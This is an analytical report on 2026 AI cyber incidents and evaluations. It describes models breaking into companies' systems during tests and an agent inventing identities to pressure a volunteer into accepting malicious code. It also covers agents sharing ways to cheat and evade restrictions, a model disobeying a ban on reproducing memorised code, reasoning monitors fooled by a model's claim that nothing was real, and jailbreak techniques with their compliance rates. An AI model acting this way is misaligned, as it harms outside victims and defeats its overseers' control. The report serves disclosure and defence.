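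Anthropic had also found some reassurance in the research model's decision to stop. When researchers reran that model, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The September summary adds that Opus 4.7 deleted some of its victim's records, which the July account did not mention. Each of these corrections makes the incidents look worse. Anthropic says it hurried to disclose, and a quick report with mistakes is more useful to victims than a perfect one months later, but readers should treat the first account of such an incident as provisional.

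Newer models did better, but the problem remained. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

Anthropic's results also cast some doubt on OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read a model's reasoning. A new monitor of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A company can therefore keep every transcript and still fail to recognise an attack in one. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's public models, would have caught this attack.

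### One testing firm, several developers

Irregular's error had affected other developers. On August 5, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Information had published the story earlier that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

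Google took much longer to disclose its break-ins. On September 18, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, Google knew for about seven weeks before it told the public. Google did contact the affected companies, and *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (Hindustan Times) reports that it also notified authorities.

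ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google did not announce the break-ins because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. In each case Gemini stopped once it recognised that it was in a real company's systems. But by then it had broken in, and the isolation that should have kept it off the internet had failed. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but later reruns suggested that it usually would not have. Without similar reruns for Gemini, outsiders can't tell whether it would reliably stop.

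Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same testing firm, which had made the same mistake for each of them, so their cases are not fully independent. Some press accounts also count OpenAI among the firm's affected clients, but the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research environment.

### When the tester publishes

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

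AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the alert. The models belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI held the transcripts and decided what to publish. A developer that lets outsiders test its models may therefore have more incidents on the public record than competitors that keep their tests private.

The incident involving Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 was milder, as the model attacked nobody. It left a test environment built with AISI's software, but AISI was not running the test. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the US firm Frontier Security had used the software, which AISI makes freely available. According to The Next Web (2026), someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and the model went online and looked up the answer to its task.

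Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. The company may have had little to add, since Frontier ran the test without it. When outsiders test an open-weight model, incidents become public only if the testers choose to report them.

### The incident OpenAI did not report

In early September, outside researchers revealed that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers, starting in May. The agents used the wiki to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. About half the names they signed suggested a link to OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carried Reuters' reporting, OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people told Reuters that some investigators wanted a wider inquiry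 but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. CNA also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had made them public. OpenAI's detailed report on Hugging Face may therefore not have been typical of how it handled such events.

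On September 16, OpenAI introduced a process for reporting misaligned behaviour and described six further cases, the earliest from October 2025. In two of them, models uploaded files to public websites without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists new deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. That exception would cover most of the break-ins in the table, including the one at Hugging Face.

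### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its search, and it published its own findings nine days after OpenAI did. Judging by the dates, Anthropic's search then seems to have led Irregular to notify other developers. Neither company had known of the configuration error until days before Anthropic told Irregular about it on July 27, and Irregular notified the other developers before the end of the month. Hugging Face's decision to publish on July 16 therefore probably helped to expose break-ins at companies it had never heard from.

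However, the chain spread information between companies better than it informed the public. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists reported them. AISI detected its incident through its own monitoring. There is no sign that OpenAI's announcement contributed to the detection, although AISI began auditing past evaluations afterwards.

This history makes it unsafe to assume that a developer with no reported incidents has had none. Anthropic had had unreported incidents since January without knowing it. The victims hadn't noticed the attacks, Anthropic's ordinary checks hadn't caught them, and its first deliberate search found only three of the four incidents it now knows about.

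Outsiders learn much more when a developer reports that it searched its records and found nothing than when it stays silent. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 50% chance that a developer has had one such incident and a 50% chance that it has searched for one. Suppose also that a search finds the incident 75% of the time and that the developer publishes what it finds 80% of the time. It would then publish a real incident only 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8). If it says nothing, the chance that it has had an incident falls from 50% to about 41%. If it honestly announces that it searched and found nothing, the chance falls to 20%. The announcement is especially useful if it states how many transcripts the company examined and how it chose them.

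A developer's silence isn't evidence that it is hiding a break-in. The developer may never have hired Irregular, may isolate its tests properly, or may have models too weak to break into other systems. It may also test so little that its models have few chances to escape, which would be worrying for a different reason. Nothing in the public record distinguishes these developers from one that found a break-in and didn't disclose it.

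### A gap in the law

No law appears to have required any of these public accounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines them mainly as events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The reports also go to a state office rather than to the public. Data-breach laws may require a notice when personal data leaks, but they don't require a developer to explain how its model came to attack someone.

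Disclosing an incident also carries legal risk. After OpenAI's disclosure, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times. A company that keeps an incident private is less likely to receive such a request.

In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to extend its law to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which suggests it did not think the law already clearly covered them. A legal duty to report would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so reporting would no longer put it at a disadvantage. In September OpenAI acknowledged that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

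How much an amendment would reveal depends on which incidents it requires developers to report. If it covered only serious harm, Google could still have decided that its three break-ins did not qualify. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered the incidents at Google and Meta and all four at Anthropic, but perhaps not the one involving the German wiki, which anyone was allowed to edit. Neither version would reveal incidents that developers had not yet found, unless the law also required developers to look for them.

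## What outside tests of released models show

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who tests the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, without reporting any cyber results. CAISI, the American testing centre, downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and finished its assessment on July 8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Buyers in Grossman's example must guess what an unlabelled box holds, whereas outsiders can test a model with published weights even if its developer reports nothing.

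Even a tester who runs a model privately can underestimate it by using a bad setting. To guard against this, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Testers of closed models depend much more on the developer. To measure what Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do at their best, CAISI used versions without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face.

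Outside tests can also correct a developer's overly favorable picture of its own model. DeepSeek's own figures made its V4 Pro model look about as capable as leading American models that were two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's figures may still be accurate, since CAISI reproduced the company's score on the one science test it checked. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, as Milgrom's salesman would. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of them were not public.

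### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI's July 2026 study measured how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models in hacking. Each model attempted 70 narrow tasks (18 beginner, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert), with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model also made 10 runs at the 32-step attack in "The Last Ones". AISI then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

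On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. On the network, it matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

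A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in skill. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every T months and open models lag by L months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. Lyptus Research estimated that open models trail by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, which gives a factor of two.

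These factors are based on an assumption of steady progress, but progress in the spring of 2026 was uneven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, two months before GLM-5.2, and were far ahead of it. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. An open-weight model released in June can therefore match a model from February and still be much weaker than one from April. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will make a jump like the one in April.

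The lag is measured between release dates, so it also leaves out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release, such as Mythos Preview's six weeks. The estimate is most useful to defenders, who want to know how long they have before an ability now restricted by a company's safeguards becomes available without them. It is less useful for judging how far apart the companies' research is.

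### Kimi K3 and the difference between progress and a break-in

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two government institutes published a joint assessment on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used only a small set of tests and call the results preliminary. The average for the leading American models on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

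| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The second row matters more to a victim than the first, because it counts only the exploits that would let an attacker run any program. CAISI's ExploitBench score measures what share of the test's signs of progress a model reaches, so a model can score 32% by crashing the software and reading some of its memory without taking control. OpenAI scores the test more generously, so CAISI's percentages can't be compared with the 100% in Astra's system card.

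Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks doesn't prove that it can't take control. A model with a true success rate of 7% on tasks like these would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. But the gap between 0 and 20 is far too large to be due to chance.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones" in one of its 10 runs. The institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The strongest closed models had completed the attack in six or seven of 10 runs. With so few runs, however, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in April and 6 of 10 in the results that AISI published in May, which appear in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). That change could also be due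 to chance.

A low success rate matters less when an attacker can easily try again. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, seven independent runs would have a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). On a real network, though, failed runs might alert someone.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* later supported the main finding with a private test on hardware that did not belong to Moonshot. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on it. On FrontierCyber, where a model must research unknown flaws in real software and devices, Kimi K3 made progress but did not complete any tasks. Irregular believes the best closed models lead more in their ability to keep a long operation on course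 after setbacks than in basic knowledge.

### What 400 points mean

To place models on one chart, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the fitted values are those that best explain which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's charts, the chance p that a model solves a task follows

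p/(1 − p) = 10^((θ − δ)/400)

The left side is the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the right side is 1 and the model succeeds half the time. A model with 400 more points has ten times the odds, 10 to 1, so it succeeds 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. The same 400 points raise a 10% chance to 53%, but a 1% chance to only 9%. A large lead on the chart can therefore make little practical difference on tasks that are easy for both models or nearly impossible for both.

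In CAISI's test of general ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. One number would poorly describe a model that was good at attacking websites but bad at attacking browsers. Kimi K3's position on the cyber chart is based only on ExploitBench, a browser test, whereas the other models' positions are based on several kinds of task. CAISI therefore gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but the margin can't correct for skills that ExploitBench doesn't measure.

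### Why the testers' answers differ

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and AISI put it five months behind. The estimates differ mainly because CAISI and AISI measured different things. CAISI gave equal weight to five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro was close to the best models in mathematics but scored 46% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. For cyber, CAISI used a single benchmark of capture-the-flag challenges. It ran only some of them on V4 Pro and estimated the model's score of 32% from those.

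AISI's five-month estimate comes only from its narrow hacking tasks. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. AISI's evidence therefore suggests a lag of more than seven months for long attacks, close to CAISI's overall figure. The five-month estimate is more relevant to a company worried about someone using V4 Pro to write a single exploit than to one worried about an unattended break-in.

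When the two institutes measured similar skills, they agreed. Both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6.

Estimates for the newer GLM-5.3 also differ. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, CAISI's September 17 assessment, which followed its joint report on Kimi K3, put the model about four months behind on its cyber tests. Barry used a different index of cyber tests and estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a short analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

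The April jump may explain much of this disagreement. If both estimates count back from GLM-5.3's release in August, CAISI's matches the model to the frontier in April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and Epoch AI's matches it to the frontier in January or February, before the jump. Few models have a level of skill between those two, so a modest difference in GLM-5.3's score can change its estimated lag by two or three months.

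| Model | Who estimated | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five areas, one of them cyber | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
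| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by Kumari | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### GLM-5.3: a warning from the developer, then tests by a competitor

Z.ai had said nothing about GLM-5.2's hacking skills. When it announced the successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

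Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so the improvement came from further training, not a larger model. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel.

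Z.ai's announcement was both an advertisement and a warning, like Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai presented the model as a defensive tool. It added filters for risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which argues that GLM-5.3 made the kind of autonomous exploit-building seen in Mythos Preview available to anyone, with no meaningful safeguards. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference that chance could easily explain. On Anthropic's internal Binary Exploitation benchmark,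 GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a malicious web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The model worked for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another trial, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours, including 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

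The model refused a plainly malicious request. It complied 64% of the time when the researchers described the job as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning. It complied every time after a third method, called abliteration, which alters the model's weights to suppress refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut refusals from over 90% to about 2% or 3% while leaving the model's general scientific ability broadly intact. Other developers published abliterated versions within days of the model's release.

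Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and cheap open-weight models threaten its business. It used the results to argue for independent government testing of highly capable models and for safeguards around them. A company that sells access to closed models can provide such safeguards much more easily than one that gives its weights away. Anthropic also chose which tests to run and which sessions to describe. Readers can't tell from its account of the browser exploit how many other sessions produced nothing.

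On the other hand, the main result is unflattering to Anthropic's product. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its capabilities, then reported that a free, downloadable model did about as well on a leading test. The comparison does support Anthropic's earlier prediction that such skills would spread, so the company also gained something from it.

Much of the evidence can be checked without trusting Anthropic. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and rerun ExploitBench, and the browser's maintainer, whom Anthropic informed, can confirm the new flaws. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to that point. A model about four months behind in August would be roughly level with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's. In October, Irregular obtained its best result yet for an open-weight model.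 *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once and refused none. Irregular also works for American developers, so its results are less independent than CAISI's.

The comparison of safeguards is harder to trust. Anthropic reports that the same techniques failed against its safeguarded Claude models, but it designed the test and its own models were among those compared. Abliteration also requires access to a model's weights, which Claude's users don't have. Part of Claude's advantage therefore comes from its weights being closed, and would disappear if someone stole them.

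### The tests behind *Wired*'s report

In November 2026 *Wired* reported on research by Vals, a firm that evaluates AI models, in which open-weight models came close to the restricted American ones in attacks on simulated companies. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes the two scenarios Vals used. In the first, a model had to break into a corporate network through a public website. In the second, it had to compromise one company and use that access to reach another.

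GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model 73%. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports these figures as averages over the two scenarios. In the harder scenario, the OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek reached 21 (68%). If both scenarios count equally, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, at about 78% to 75%. DeepSeek therefore fell behind in the longer attack, much as V4 Pro did in AISI's tests.

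An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least 15 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of the most expensive OpenAI attempt. AISI had found a similar difference in July, when a full run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI and Vals both compared what models achieved per attempt, but an attacker cares more about results per dollar. On that measure, the open models are closer to the frontier than the lag in months suggests, at least for attacks they can sometimes complete, since extra attempts don't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

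Vals researcher Nikil Ravi concluded that open models were starting to catch up with the best models available through trusted-access programmes. The first scenario supports this conclusion reasonably well, the second less so. Neither account of the tests gives a score for GPT-6 Astra, which may be further ahead. Rayan Krishnan, who heads Vals, stressed that low prices also help companies that want to test their own defences.

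### Why a test can miss what a model can do

Test results depend on the software, instructions and token budget that the tester provides, as well as on the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out the answer. The token budget can matter far more. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex 10 million tokens per task instead of 2 million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

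Booz Allen tested whether nine American and nine Chinese models could break into a corporate network. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack. Booz Allen then gave the model ranked 15th an attack harness, which is software that organises a model's work and tools for a particular purpose. With the harness, that model matched Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A low rank may therefore reflect the tester's software more than the model's ability. The experiment does not show whether every weak model would improve as much, or how Claude Mythos would have done with the same harness.

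Government testers usually give every model the same simple software. This makes the comparison fair, but it may not show the full ability of any of the models. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Booz Allen's result suggests that the underestimate could be larger. Attackers can spend months adapting an open-weight model to one purpose, and they can also retrain it, which few testers have tried.

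Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that good software makes a large difference. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest on the platform HackerOne. Contestants, some of whom used Claude or GPT, looked for flaws in the live networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other organisations. Tenzai's own experts and tools presumably contributed a lot, so the result doesn't rank the models. It does show that skilled people can use an open-weight model to find flaws that matter in real systems, though finding a flaw for a reward is much less than completing a break-in undetected.

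Other features of tests make models look more capable than they are. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and they give the attacker a foothold inside from the start. A model whose attack is easy to detect can score as well on "The Last Ones" as a stealthy one, although a real security team might stop it within a few steps. AISI says that its results do not show how models would perform against well-defended companies.

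Memory can also inflate scores. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that has memorized the original can look for changed lines, which is much easier than working out why code is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the original code was in the training data. When Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached the right answers. Anthropic's browser session, which found unknown flaws, is therefore stronger evidence than another ExploitBench score.

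### Models made weaker before release

Better elicitation can bring out more of a released model's ability, but outside testers still can't measure a version that the developer didn't release. Moonshot AI deliberately made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the filtered version by November 4 and said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

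The filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still outperformed Kimi K3. General programming skill is useful for hacking, so removing the cyber data leaves much of the ability in place. Users can also train the published weights on their own cyber data. Moonshot's two scores don't show how much of the lost skill that would restore, or what it would cost. An outside tester could find out by retraining the model, which would give a better estimate of the risk than testing it as released.

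Filtering makes open weights weaker evidence of what Chinese developers can build, because a released model sets only a lower limit on its developer's ability. If an outside tester found K3.1 Pro six months behind the American frontier, part of that lag might reflect Moonshot's choice to filter rather than a limit on its skill, and the estimate would not separate the two. If more companies filter their open releases, the measured lag could grow while the real gap between laboratories stays the same or shrinks.

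Moonshot's disclosure of both scores is therefore unusually informative. If it had published the weights without comment, outsiders could have tested the weaker model but would have had no reason to suspect that a stronger one existed. They can now test K3.1 Pro, but they have to rely on Moonshot's own report for the version that scored 90.5%.

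## What companies see in their own usage records

The best evidence of how attackers use closed-weight models is in the providers' usage records, which contain users' requests and the models' replies. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates these records as the clearest and most detailed source on AI use in real attacks. Outsiders can't read them. They can test what a model can do, but to learn how attackers use it they depend on threat reports, in which companies describe some of the misuse they have found.

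### From an automated flag to a published case

A large provider handles too many conversations for its staff to read, so software screens them first. Anthropic uses classifiers, which score conversations for signs of misuse, and probes, which look for such signs in a model's internal activity. Many legitimate users, such as security staff testing their own networks, ask for the same things as attackers. A very sensitive detector therefore gives investigators too many false alarms, while a less sensitive one misses attacks that resemble ordinary work.

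Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a provider's 100 million sessions belong to attacks, and that a classifier flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 950 attack sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions belong to attacks. If investigators have time to review 5,000 flagged sessions and pick them at random, they find about 47 attack sessions. A company with twice as many investigators would find about 94, even if attackers used both companies' models equally. Real investigators start with the sessions that look worst, which helps them find more attacks but leaves the milder-looking ones unread.

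Investigators then try to work out who is behind an account and which other accounts belong to the same operation. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), one clue was a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. The activity also overlapped with that of groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. Attackers without a public history are harder to identify, and the records can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the logs tied the attacks to the keys' rightful owners.

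Banning the accounts stops the misuse, but the provider can then no longer see what the attacker does, and the attacker may register again or move to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban. The provider can also warn victims if the logs contain enough to identify them.

Finally, the provider decides what to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Providers mostly report routine crime in aggregate, if at all. For example, Anthropic based a separate analysis on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

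Even a complete usage log shows only what people and models wrote, and some of that may be false. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, operators of a Russian campaign asked OpenAI's models to find incidents the campaign could falsely take credit for. Models also produce false claims of success. A provider therefore needs outside evidence, often from the victim, to establish what happened.

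### Anthropic's espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

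The attackers built a framework in which Claude divided an attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other instances of itself. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The tools were mostly standard open-source security testing programs.

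Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved three later steps: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic bases its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but does not explain how it weighed these factors.

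The human share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the human work took five to 20 minutes. Humans accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, but their share was much larger when measured by the importance of the decisions.

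Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. The model often overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection. The bans may not have ended every intrusion, because the attackers appear to have passed their access to other teams, who could have kept using that access without Claude.

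Security researchers complained that the report gave them very little to check. It names no victims and includes no transcripts or indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders look for in their own systems. It also doesn't set out the evidence for a link to the Chinese state. In September 2026, Anthropic itself called the campaign the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

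According to the report, Anthropic shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Publishing it would have had drawbacks, since victims may not want publicity and the fingerprints of common open-source tools would match many legitimate security tests. But publishing the addresses of the attackers' servers could have helped other possible targets, and private sharing doesn't help outside researchers test the company's claims.

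Anthropic's September 2026 report is much easier to check. It includes indicators of compromise, the names of malware and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts. Outsiders can use the indicators to confirm that an attacker reached a particular network, but they would need to examine the transcripts to confirm that a model did 80% or 90% of the work.

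### The 2026 reports side by side

The latest reports from the four largest publishers differ so much in purpose that they are hard to read as one series. OpenAI's came out on October 8. Google's is the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, and Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* summarises it. Microsoft (2026) includes AI in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, and Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) covers the main findings. The malware library Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups for Anthropic's report, which describes at least two more.

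| | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, October | Google, November | Microsoft, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2025 to August 2026 | One operation's articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 | Published about ten weeks after the previous edition | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Cases | At least 39 numbered groups, across seven kinds of harm | Two influence operations | Selected cases | Trends and selected cases |
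| Total of bans or flags | 832 cyber bans, in a separate analysis of an earlier period | Number of accounts withheld | No known total | No known total; gives shares of intrusions |
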